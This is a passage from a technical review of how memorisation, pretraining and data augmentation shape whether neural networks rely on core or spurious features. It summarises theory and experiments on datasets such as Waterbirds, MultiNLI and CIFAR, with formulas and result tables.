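where $k$ is the number of minority examples, $d$ is the dimension of the input, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants, and $n$ is large enough. The number of memorised examples is therefore only part of the cost, and reading the core feature more accurately does not guarantee that ERM will rely on it. Nor does the failure require more weights than examples, as this model had 300 weights for 1,000 examples.

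### What happens without anything to memorise?

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, use a similar model to separate the effect of memorisation from that of the spurious correlation. Their input is

$$x = (x_y,\; \gamma x_a,\; \epsilon)$$

where $x_y$ is the core feature, $x_a$ is the spurious feature, $\gamma$ is a scaling factor and $\epsilon$ is noise specific to each example. The spurious attribute $a$ agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of training examples and in half of the test examples.

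A simulation with $\rho = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 5$ compared the same kind of model trained with and without the noise. Both models relied on the spurious feature at first. Without the noise, the model could fit the minority only by shifting weight to the core feature, and it ended up classifying new minority examples perfectly. With the noise, the model memorised the minority training examples and reached zero training loss, but failed on new minority examples.

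They prove the same contrast for very large training sets and a very weak penalty on large weights (regularisation). As the noise shrinks to zero, the probability that ERM predicts the correct label for a new example approaches 1. If the noise does not shrink, and both its dimension and $\gamma$ are large enough, the probability that ERM predicts $a$ approaches 1 instead. ERM then gets nearly every minority example wrong, and its accuracy on the test data is about 50%.

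The proof establishes the second half of the theorem only under stricter conditions than the theorem states. Bayat and colleagues require only that $\rho$ exceed 0.501 and that the dimension of the noise be much larger than $\log n$. But the last step of their proof relies on the theorem of Puli and colleagues, which requires a minority below 10% and a dimension that grows with the number of minority examples. The proof also assumes that the core feature has no noise, although the model allows some. Under these stricter conditions, there is ample noise with which to memorise every exception.

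Real networks do not fail as completely as the theorem predicts. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 trained by ERM correctly classified 57.3% of new images of waterbirds on land. A network that used only the background would have got almost all of them wrong, so this one evidently used the bird as well.

### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues turned their account into a training method, memorisation-aware training (MAT). It starts with two auxiliary networks, each trained on a random half of the data. For every training image, MAT takes the prediction of the network that did not see that image and so could not have memorised it. After a calibration step, this gives a probability $\bar p(y \mid x_i)$ for each label. MAT then trains a new network $f$ with the loss

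$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(\text{softmax}(f(x_i) + \log \bar p(\cdot \mid x_i)),\; y_i\big)$$

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that the auxiliary networks rely on the background and give 95% probability to the label it suggests. Before $f$ has learned anything, the loss is then about 0.05 on a majority image and 3.0 on a minority image. Learning the background again would gain $f$ little on the majority and make the minority worse, so most of the possible improvement comes from learning the bird.

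Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets that Bayat and colleagues tested. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, the task is to judge whether an online comment is toxic. ERM and MAT used group labels only to select a model on validation data, while GroupDRO also used them in training.

| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | MAT |
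|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 69.5 | 73.8 | 74.0 |

Bayat and colleagues started the ERM models in this table from a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and from BERT for text, so pretraining alone did not prevent the failure on CelebA. They did not augment the images, although "ERM" usually includes both pretraining and augmentation.

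The ERM figure for CelebA is also somewhat unstable. When Bayat and colleagues selected models without group labels, ERM scored 54.3%, seven points higher than when they used the labels, even though the labels should have improved selection. MAT scored 89.9% without the labels, so its advantage over ERM is far larger than this seven-point difference.

The gains fit the memorisation account but do not prove it, because MAT increases the loss on minority images, and emphasising the minority can raise worst-group accuracy whether or not memorisation caused the problem. Bayat and colleagues provide more direct evidence by estimating self-influence for the images in Waterbirds. Self-influence is the change in the probability a model assigns to an example's correct label when that example is added to the training set. Under ERM, it was higher for minority images than majority images, while under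 MAT it was lower overall and similar across groups.

### Traces of memorisation inside networks

To look for memorised images, Kumar trained a pretrained ResNet-50 to convergence on Waterbirds, then blurred each training image and checked whether the predicted label changed. It changed for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Kumar concludes that the network had fitted the minority groups through fragile, image-specific details. But blurring also removes the fine detail of the bird and leaves the colours of the background, so a network that used both bird and background without memorising anything could respond similarly. The experiment also covers only one dataset and one training run.

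You, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, traced the effect to particular channels (the outputs of individual filters) in a network. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM, zeroed up to three of the channels with the largest weights or gradients, and measured accuracy on the training images again. Accuracy changed by as much as 11.96 percentage points on a minority group, but by no more than 2.15 on the majority groups. When they repeated the search within single layers, the sensitive channels were spread over several early layers instead of being confined to the last few.

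You et al. found that when they damaged the network, training accuracy fell but accuracy on new minority images stayed relatively stable. This favours memorisation over the explanation that minority images lie closer to the boundary between the classes, where any damage changes more predictions. If that were the cause, accuracy on new minority images should have fallen too.

This network memorised only modestly, however. It correctly classified only 47.8% of the training images of landbirds on water and 69.6% of those of waterbirds on land, about 12 points more than on test images of the same groups. The largest effect of removing channels amounted to at most 22 images. The experiment therefore located some memorised examples in a network that had not fitted all its exceptions.

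You et al. also tried to undo the memorisation by fine-tuning the network so that its features matched those of a copy without the most sensitive 0.01% of channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points on Waterbirds and 10.77 on CelebA with ResNet-50, and by 23.83 and 9.45 with a small vision transformer. The fine-tuning also added a new loss function and strong augmentation, which can itself disrupt memorisation, so we cannot attribute the whole gain to removing those channels.

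## How does pretraining change the number of examples needed and what gets memorised?

The count of exceptions in Waterbirds suggests that ERM is more likely to rely on the bird if the network can recognise birds accurately. Its accuracy depends on how many labelled examples it has and how many it needs. Pretraining can reduce the number it needs, and linear regression is the simplest model for calculating the reduction.

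### Fewer features need fewer labels

Suppose that the label is a weighted sum of $p$ fixed features plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. ERM with squared loss (least squares) fits the weights to $n$ labelled examples. If $n$ is much larger than $p$, the expected excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise, is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

because the model has to estimate every weight from noisy labels, and each weight adds about $\sigma^2/n$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 10,000 raw features, an excess error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 labels. If a pretrained backbone condenses the input to 100 features, a linear probe needs only about 1,000.

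The condensed features may miss something that helps to predict the label. This leaves a bias $b^2$ that no number of labels removes, and least squares treats the missing part as extra noise:

$$b^2 + \frac{(\sigma^2 + b^2)\,p}{n}$$

With $b^2 = 0.05$, the linear probe needs about 2,100 labels instead of 1,000. Regression on the raw features gives a lower error than the probe only with more than about 198,000 labels.

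### Rare directions are expensive under shift

These formulas assume that the test data come from the training distribution. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) considers the case in which the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. Let $\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_T$ be the covariance matrices of the features in training and testing, and suppose for now that the features have mean zero. The estimated weights then have errors with covariance of about $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Sigma_S^{-1}$, so the weight on a feature that hardly varies in training is very uncertain. Such an error does more damage the more the feature varies at test time, and the excess error on the test data is about

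$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_S^{-1}\Sigma_T\right)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a shift, the trace equals $p$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

For example, a task might have two uncorrelated features. The first has variance 1 in both training and testing, and the second has variance 0.01 in training and 1 in testing. The first contributes 1 to the trace, while the second contributes $1/0.01 = 100$. The total is 101 instead of 2, so the task needs about 50 times as many labels as it would without the shift. Validation data from the training distribution would not reveal the problem, because the second feature contributes only 1 there.

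To help, the representation has to make the training and test inputs more alike. Multiplying the second feature by ten would not do this, because its variance would grow a hundredfold in both training and testing, leaving their ratio unchanged. For example, the second feature might be a kind of outline common in sketches but rare in photographs. A backbone that maps a sketched dog and a photographed dog to similar features lets a classifier learn about sketches from photographs. If the new feature had the same variance in training and testing, the trace would fall from 101 to 2. If its variance were 0.25 in training and 1 in testing, the trace would be 5, about a twentyfold reduction.

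*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) analyses a shift in the average input. In its example, the training inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, the test inputs have mean $\alpha$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance 1. If $\Sigma_T$ is the matrix of average products of the features, which also takes in the new mean, the trace formula gives

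$$\frac{\tau^2 d + \|\alpha\|^2}{n}$$

This agrees with the paper's finding that the error bound grows as $\|\alpha\|^2/n$ when the shift is large. The paper also proves that maximum likelihood, which here is the same as ERM with squared loss, is optimal for this problem. So for at least one kind of shift, specialised methods have little room in theory to improve on plain training.

The result requires a model that can express the true relation between input and label. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* similarly assumes that the same weights are best in training and testing. A spurious correlation can break this assumption because, if the core feature is noisy, the best predictor on the training distribution also uses the spurious feature. More labelled examples then only bring ERM closer to that predictor.

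### How unlabelled data replace labels

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses how pretraining can find useful features without labels. Pretraining applies principal component analysis (PCA) to $n_u$ unlabelled examples and keeps the $m$ directions, out of $p$, in which the inputs vary most. Least squares then fits a model to $n_l$ labelled examples, using these directions as features. The inputs are Gaussian, with variance $\lambda > 1$ in one direction and 1 in all the others.

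When $m$ is smaller than $n_l$, label noise contributes

$$\frac{\sigma^2 m}{n_l - m}$$

to the error, which is close to the simple formula with $m$ in place of $p$. Keeping fewer directions lowers this term but may discard part of what predicts the label.

PCA finds the special direction only if $n_u$ exceeds $p/(\lambda - 1)^2$. With $p = 1{,}000$ and $\lambda = 3$, this threshold is 250 unlabelled examples. The squared cosine of the angle between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect estimate, is 0.5 with 1,000 examples and 0.93 with 10,000.

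The best number of PCA directions to keep depends on how much unlabelled and labelled data there is. With little of either, the model should keep almost all directions, because PCA cannot identify which ones matter. With plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, it should keep only a few. With many labels, it needs little compression.

Njaradi and colleagues also calculated that an extra unlabelled example reduces the error more than an extra labelled one over a broad range of dataset sizes. This assumes that the model keeps the best number of directions at each size.

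Njaradi and colleagues checked the predictions on Pythia, a family of language models with saved checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At each checkpoint they used PCA to reduce the model's features to a smaller number of directions, then trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labels, models with more pretraining did best with fewer directions, as predicted. But with only about 100 labels, the best number of directions was high again. They attribute this to a weak match between the task and the directions in which the features vary most.

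The same mismatch could also matter under distribution shift, since the background of a photograph may vary more than the animal in it. The theory does not cover this case because its test examples come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

### When a better pretrained model makes each label worth more

Many theories of pretraining bound the error on a new task by an expression such as

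$$n_{\text{pre}}^{-a} + n^{-b}$$

where $n_{\text{pre}}$ is the number of pretraining examples and $n$ the number of examples for the task. More pretraining shrinks the first term but leaves $b$, which determines how fast the error falls with more task data, unchanged. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, prove that $b$ can improve as well.

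They split the pretrained model into a feature extractor $g_e$ and a head $g_h$, keep both fixed, and train a small function between them, the adapter $g_a$:

$$f(x) = g_h(g_a(g_e(x)))$$

If some adapter brings this close enough to the true function, they call the function "caulkable", as if the adapter filled a gap between the two parts. Their example is a model that recognises beds in photographs and has to learn to recognise them in clip art. If the features of the two styles differ only by a rotation and a displacement, the adapter only has to learn that transformation.

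Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is then at most

$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha\beta}{2\alpha\beta + 1}}$$

Here $\alpha \le 1$ measures how smooth the head is, and $\beta$ is larger when the adapter comes from a simpler class of functions. With $\alpha = 1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2 changes the exponent from $-0.5$ to $-0.8$. Ignoring constants, the number of examples needed for an error of 0.01 falls from 10,000 to about 316. For binary classification, the bound on the excess error rate has half this exponent.

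The proof assumes bounded outputs and noise without heavy tails, which are standard conditions. It also relies on a more demanding assumption, that additional pretraining produces a model that needs a simpler adapter. Fukuchi and colleagues do not give a training algorithm that guarantees this, and they describe finding one as an open question.

Their experiments support the assumption indirectly. They pretrained two networks on the other styles in Office-Home and adapted them to clip art. The larger one, with 68 million parameters, did best with a single-layer adapter, while the smaller one, with 26 million, needed a deeper adapter. They found a similar pattern when they attached image encoders of two sizes to a language model. But they varied the adapter's depth rather than the number of labelled examples, so the experiments do not measure sample complexity. The method also needs labelled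 examples from the target domain, which are not available in domain generalisation.

### Does fine-tuning reuse the pretrained features?

Unlike a linear probe or an adapter, full fine-tuning can change the pretrained features. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyse this in diagonal linear networks, where the overall weight on each input feature is built from products of two trainable weights. They train such a network on one regression task, then fine-tune it on another until it fits every example.

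Many combinations of weights fit the second task, and gradient descent finds the one that minimises a penalty. This penalty depends on the overall size of the initial weights and on their size in the first layer relative to the second. Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes. In the table, $a_i$ is the weight on feature $i$ after pretraining and $b_i$ is the weight after fine-tuning. Learning is "lazy" if the network's features hardly change and "rich" if they adapt to the task.

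| Regime | Penalty | What reduces the number of examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | $\sum_i \lvert b_i \rvert$ | The new task uses few features, whether or not pretraining used them |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | $\sum_i b_i^2 / \lvert a_i \rvert$ | The new task uses the same features as pretraining |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | $\sum_i b_i^2$ | Neither of these |
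| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Intermediate form | The new task uses a small subset of the pretrained features |

Pretraining therefore reduces the number of examples needed in only two of the four regimes. Anguita and colleagues prove that no network can have both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest preference for pretrained features, so the best starting weights depend on the task.

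They tested the theory with a ResNet-18 pretrained on 98 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned on the remaining two. Across fifty random choices of the two classes, smaller initial weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images, while larger initial weights throughout the network reduced it. Some intermediate settings ranked in an unexpected order, but those differences were not statistically significant. The formula for the error relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but the formula matched their simulations.

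### How much data is pretraining worth?

For a number from real networks, the classic measurement is that of Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights and others from pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they estimated how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. When Python data were scarce, this amount $D_T$ followed the formula

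$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\alpha}\, N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ is the number of parameters. For pretraining on English text, $k = 1.9 \times 10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives $D_T \approx 1.4 \times 10^8$ characters, about 475 times the fine-tuning data. Hernandez and colleagues read a factor of about 1,000 from their measured curves for the same case, so the formula's value is about half the measured one. With ten times as much Python, the formula's factor falls to about 72. If half of the pretraining data is code in other programming languages, the factor for the original case rises to about 1,800.

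Pretraining could even do harm when Python data was plentiful. Models with one million parameters did better when trained from scratch if they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" and say that better tuning might remove it. They tested only on Python from the same source as the training data, and they counted characters, not labelled examples. The factor of 475 therefore doesn't carry over to image classifiers or to accuracy under shift.

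*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses another formula, which includes the amount of pretraining data:

$$L = (G + A\,q^{-\alpha})\, f^{-\beta} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $q$ is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, $f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants. Solving for the number of examples that would give the same loss without pretraining shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by

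$$\left(\frac{G + A}{G + A\,q^{-\alpha}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The solution printed in the paper has this ratio upside down, which would mean that pretraining reduces the effective amount of data. Unlike the multiplier in Hernandez and colleagues' formula, this one does not shrink as the fine-tuning set grows, but it has an upper limit because pretraining reduces only the term with $A$. If $A$ were nine times $G$ and $\beta$ were 0.5, pretraining could multiply the effective data by at most 100.

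A model may also appear to need few labels because its pretraining data contained the benchmark. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, cites evidence that some strong results on tabular data with only a few examples cannot be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmark.

### Learning from the exceptions

Without pretraining, a network may have to memorise the exceptions to a spurious rule, because a few hundred exceptions cannot determine 10,000 weights. If pretraining has reduced the core feature to a pattern that a few dozen examples can determine, the network can learn that pattern from the exceptions instead.

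Pretraining probably helps models learn core features more than spurious ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) treats core information as typically high-dimensional and the feature that distinguishes the groups, such as the background, as low-dimensional. By the formula $\sigma^2 p/n$, the low-dimensional feature needs few labels even without pretraining. The paper assumes that a stronger pretrained model needs fewer dimensions for the task and partly separates the core feature from the group feature, but it doesn't derive this from how such models are trained.

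*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pretrained models learn from exceptions to a spurious correlation. The models were fine-tuned on the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, with word overlap instead of negation as the spurious feature. In the 393,000 training examples, the first sentence usually implies the second if it contains all of the second sentence's words. Only 727 examples with complete overlap break this rule. HANS is a test set built to expose models that rely on overlap. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply "The manager saw the tourists".

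Tu and colleagues ran a second experiment on recognising paraphrases, using pairs of questions from the website Quora. Two questions with exactly the same words are usually paraphrases, and only 247 training pairs are exceptions. The PAWS test set contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, but RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text.

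| Model | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random initial weights | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large, pretrained | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, pretrained | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Accuracy on HANS was no better than guessing without pretraining, and it rose with model size and the amount of pretraining. To test whether the exceptions in the training set were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed examples in which the second sentence did not follow from the first, starting with those where the two sentences overlapped most. Removing 6.4% of the data this way left most of the pretrained models close to guessing on HANS, while removing the same number of random examples had little effect. The pretrained models had evidently learned from the exceptions, and pretraining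 alone had not given them a complete solution.

The figure of 727 understates how common the exceptions were. The experiment removed 6.4% of the data, or about 25,000 examples, most of which have only partial overlap, so it does not show that 727 examples would have been enough on their own.

Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS, where three of the four pretrained models scored below the model trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues suspected that models need more examples to learn the PAWS pattern, so they trained models directly on each challenge set. With up to 11,990 examples, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS has longer sentences with more complex syntax. Pretraining thus reduces the number of exceptions a model needs more for some patterns than for others, and 247 were too few for PAWS.

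### What pretrained models memorise

Random wrong labels test memorisation more cleanly than minority groups do, because no general pattern explains them. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT to find names of people, places and organisations in text after randomly changing up to half of the training labels. Accuracy on new text rose quickly, levelled off for several passes through the data while the model had not yet fitted the wrong labels, then fell as the model memorised those labels. With 30% of the labels wrong, the validation score during the plateau was only 0.9% lower than with clean labels.

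The same architecture with random initial weights had no such middle phase. It also forgot more, with 9.9% of the training examples on one dataset going from right to wrong at least once during training, compared with 3.0% for pretrained BERT. Unlike BERT, a ResNet pretrained on images began to memorise wrong labels immediately, so the long delay may be specific to pretrained language models.

Tänzer and colleagues also measured how many examples BERT needed to learn a rare class. They removed sentences containing place names from the training set until only a few remained. BERT needed about 25 examples before it predicted the class at all, and its score levelled off at around 100. In biomedical text, the minimum was almost 50. With fewer examples, BERT fitted the training set about as well but did worse on new text, as one would expect if it had memorised the examples. So "a few dozen examples"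 is about right for a simple category of names, but PAWS shows that harder patterns can need far more.

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) ran similar experiments on images in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They pretrained a network on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or CIFAR-100. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the labels with random ones and averaged the test error over all noise levels. Forward correction is a specialised method that estimates how the labels were corrupted.

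| Training | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 28.7 | 55.4 |
| From scratch, with forward correction | 25.5 | 52.6 |
| Pretrained | 15.9 | 39.1 |
| Pretrained, with forward correction | 15.7 | 42.8 |

Pretraining reduced the error far more than forward correction did. Once the network was pretrained, forward correction made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and increased the error on CIFAR-100. Comparing only networks trained from scratch would have made forward correction look more useful than it is in practice.

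Part of the gain may come from shorter training. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the pretrained networks for 10 passes through the data and the networks without pretraining for 100, which gave the second group more time to memorise wrong labels. Stopping earlier would not help a network without pretraining as much, because it still has to learn its features. The gain did not depend on pretraining with the same kinds of object. Removing 153 related classes from ImageNet gave an error of 14.5 on CIFAR-10, slightly lower than before.

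Pretraining also helped with rare classes. Hendrycks and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 so that the largest class had 5,000 images and the smallest 250. In the most uneven version, networks trained from scratch misclassified 26.0% of test images from the rarer classes. SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples by blending images of the same class, reduced this to 21.7%, and pretraining to 8.8%. On CIFAR-100, where the smallest class had 25 images, the corresponding errors were 72.0%, 61.0% and 41.8%. These results show that pretraining reduces the number of examples needed, but not that it overcomes a spurious correlation, because the rare classes had no misleading background.

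More recent experiments fit the idea that noisy labels favour simpler representations. When Njaradi and colleagues corrupted the training labels for their Pythia probes, the best number of directions fell, as their theory predicts. But pretraining does not prevent image networks from memorising minority groups, as You and colleagues showed with a pretrained network on Waterbirds.

Stopping fine-tuning early avoids memorising wrong labels, but it can also keep a model from learning the exceptions. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI, overall validation accuracy levelled off after about three to five passes through the training data, while accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth.

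### Pretraining can make the spurious feature easier to use

The same mechanism can reduce the core feature's influence. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports that Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that two things predict how much a feature influences a fine-tuned language model: how easily it can be extracted from the pretrained model, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) also describes this tendency and notes that researchers measure extractability with probes.

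*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites similar evidence for images from a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen, in which two image features predicted the label equally well. The trained networks usually relied more on the feature that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. They sometimes relied more on a less predictive feature because its relation to the label was linear. Pretraining determines the state of the network before fine-tuning, so it can strengthen either kind of feature.

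The theory of Anguita and colleagues uses the penalty $\sum_i b_i^2/|a_i|$, where $a_i$ is the pretrained weight of feature $i$ and $b_i$ is its fine-tuned weight. If the background has a pretrained weight of 4 and the bird has a pretrained weight of 1, the penalty for relying on the background is a quarter of the penalty for relying on the bird at the same fine-tuned weight. The few exceptions then have to outweigh both the majority of the training data and the preference from pretraining.

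Fazla and Hashemi's condition for learning the spurious feature first, $\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$, leads to the same conclusion. When 95% of the examples are in majority groups ($\alpha = 0.95$), a background of strength 2 and a bird of strength 1 give $1.8 > 1$, so the network learns the background first. If pretraining triples both strengths, the condition becomes $5.4 > 3$ and the order stays the same. If it triples only the bird's strength, the condition fails, because 1.8 is less than 3. A better backbone therefore helps with a spurious correlation only if it improves the core feature more than the spurious one, and its accuracy on ordinary test data does not show whether it does.

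## How does data augmentation change what a model learns?

Like pretraining, data augmentation can make a core feature easier or harder to learn than a spurious one. With augmentation, however, engineers choose which properties of the training images to alter. Researchers have explained the benefits of augmentation in three ways. The altered images may act as more data. They may teach the network invariance, so that it gives a cow and its mirror image the same label. Or they may change how quickly the network learns each feature, and therefore which features it uses.

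### Is it more data or invariance?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured the value of augmentation in extra images. They trained networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and fitted curves for accuracy as a function of the number of images $x$. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the augmentation is worth

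$$f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}(f_{\text{aug}}(x)) - x$$

extra images. TrivialAug, which applies one of 14 common alterations at random along with flips and crops, was worth about 100,000 extra images to a network trained on 50,000. Its value then fell quickly as the dataset grew, because many of its images look unlike real ones. Horizontal flips alone were worth less on small datasets but stayed useful for longer.

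The idea that augmentation simply acts like more data fails under distribution shift. On test images with artificial corruptions, strong augmentation helped more than any number of extra images from the training distribution. Geiping and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of inputs that augmentation produces. Some of these inputs resemble the corrupted test images, which brings an out-of-support shift closer to an in-support one.

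Invariance explains only part of augmentation's benefit. Geiping and colleagues built networks whose predictions cannot change when an image is flipped. On small and medium-sized datasets, training ordinary networks on flipped images could help more than building in this invariance alone. Augmentation also does not guarantee invariance. Azulay and Weiss (2019) found that networks trained on many shifted and rescaled images can still change their prediction when an unfamiliar image moves by one pixel.

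### Changing which features are easy to learn

In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue for the third explanation. If most cows in the training photographs face right, a network may learn what a right-facing cow looks like and memorise the few that face left. Flipping images at random makes both directions equally common, so the network learns both. Augmentation can also weaken a spurious feature. For instance, blurring a black-and-white photograph removes the fine texture of grass but leaves most of the cow.

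In their mathematical model, each input is a set of patches. One patch contains $y v_k$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$) and $v_k$ is one of $K$ core features. Feature $k$ appears in a fraction $\rho_k$ of the examples. Another patch contains strong random noise $\xi_i$ of length about $\sigma_\xi$, which differs for every example and so allows memorisation. The remaining patches contain only weak, misleading traces of the features.

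The network has two layers, and its response to a weak input $z$ is proportional to $z^q$, with $q \geq 3$. Early in training, its weights $w$ align with a feature and with the noise of example $i$ at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}(w \cdot v_k) \approx \frac{\rho_k}{2}(w \cdot v_k)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(y_i\, w \cdot \xi_i) \approx \frac{\sigma_\xi^2}{2n}(y_i\, w \cdot \xi_i)^{q-1}$$

The noise alignment starts out $\sigma_\xi$ times as large as the feature alignment. Solving both equations shows that learning the feature takes a time proportional to $1/\rho_k$, and memorising an example takes a time proportional to $n/\sigma_\xi^q$. The network therefore learns the feature first only if

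$$\rho_k > \frac{\sigma_\xi^q}{n}$$

Suppose that in 1,000 photographs of cows, 980 show a cow facing right and 20 show one facing left, and that $\sigma_\xi^q = 100$. Adding a flipped copy of every photograph gives 2,000 images, with half the cows facing each way. The table compares the learning speeds, leaving out constants.

| | Before flipping | After flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Right-facing feature | 0.98 | 0.50 |
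| Left-facing feature | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Noise of a single image | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Without flipping, the network soon learns the right-facing feature. It then memorises the 20 remaining images, because the gradient from each image's noise (0.10) is larger than the gradient from the left-facing feature (0.02). This leaves almost no gradient for learning the left-facing feature. Flipping raises that feature's share of the feature gradient from 2% to 50% and halves the gradient from each image's noise, so the network learns both features before it memorises any images.

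Shen and colleagues prove that without augmentation, the test error is at least about half the share of images with rare features. This lower bound is only 1% in this example. But if half of the cows at test time faced left, the same network would misclassify about 25% of the images. With augmentation, the error is close to zero in both cases.

Copying the rare images would not have the same effect. If each of the 20 left-facing images appeared ten times, the speed would rise to 0.17 for the left-facing feature but to 0.85 for each image's noise, so memorisation would still come first. With ten different images of each cow, all with the same feature but new noise, the speeds would be 0.17 for the feature and only 0.08 for each image's noise. Giving minority groups more weight acts like copying, which is one reason it often fails in large networks.

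In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a related model and test it on real images. They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make new versions of the training images that a network had not learned early on. Augmenting only these images, 30–40% of the data, raised accuracy by up to 2.8% and worked better than augmenting everything. Repeating the original images more than once reduced accuracy. The tests used ordinary image collections and did not examine minority groups.

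### Testing the feature explanation

Shen and colleagues' proofs depend on several simplifications:

- The network has two layers and an unusual activation function.
- The number of input dimensions is much larger than the square of the number of examples.
- Training stops once the network fits every example, and longer training might still teach it the rare features.
- The augmentation makes all the core features exactly equally common.

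The proofs also cover only noise that differs between examples. For a spurious feature shared by many images, Shen and colleagues sketch an argument that how fast a model learns it depends on how much more often it appears in one class than in the other.

They tested this case with photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. They added a row of random pixels to some of the training images, always in the upper half for cats and in the lower half for dogs. The test images had no such row. In one version of the experiment, they moved the row by up to 2 pixels in each pass through the data and left the rest of the image unchanged. Test accuracy improved even when the row stayed in its half of the image and so still revealed the class. Since only the row moved, the improvement must have come from making it harder to learn. Random cropping could raise accuracy further, probably because it moves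 the core features as well.

In another experiment, Shen and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 training set at 50,000 images but replaced some of the independent photographs with fixed, augmented copies of the others. As long as at least half of the images were independent, accuracy was almost as high as with 50,000 independent photographs. Each photograph then had at most one augmented copy, which is hardly enough to teach invariance. The result does not rule out the more-data explanation, however, because an extra image of any kind might have helped.

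A third experiment, with artificial data, counts against that explanation. Shen and colleagues started with a dataset in which the core feature appeared equally often in each of 15 positions, then added examples that all had it in the same position. Unless the noise was very strong, accuracy on balanced test data stayed the same or fell.

### Removing features and mixing images

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between augmentations that remove part of the evidence and those that mix images. In its model, every class has two features, such as an aircraft's nose and tail, and either is enough to identify it. Most images show both, but some show only one. Without augmentation, the network learns just one of the two features for each class, and which one depends on its random initial weights. It then misclassifies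 about half of the images that show only one feature.

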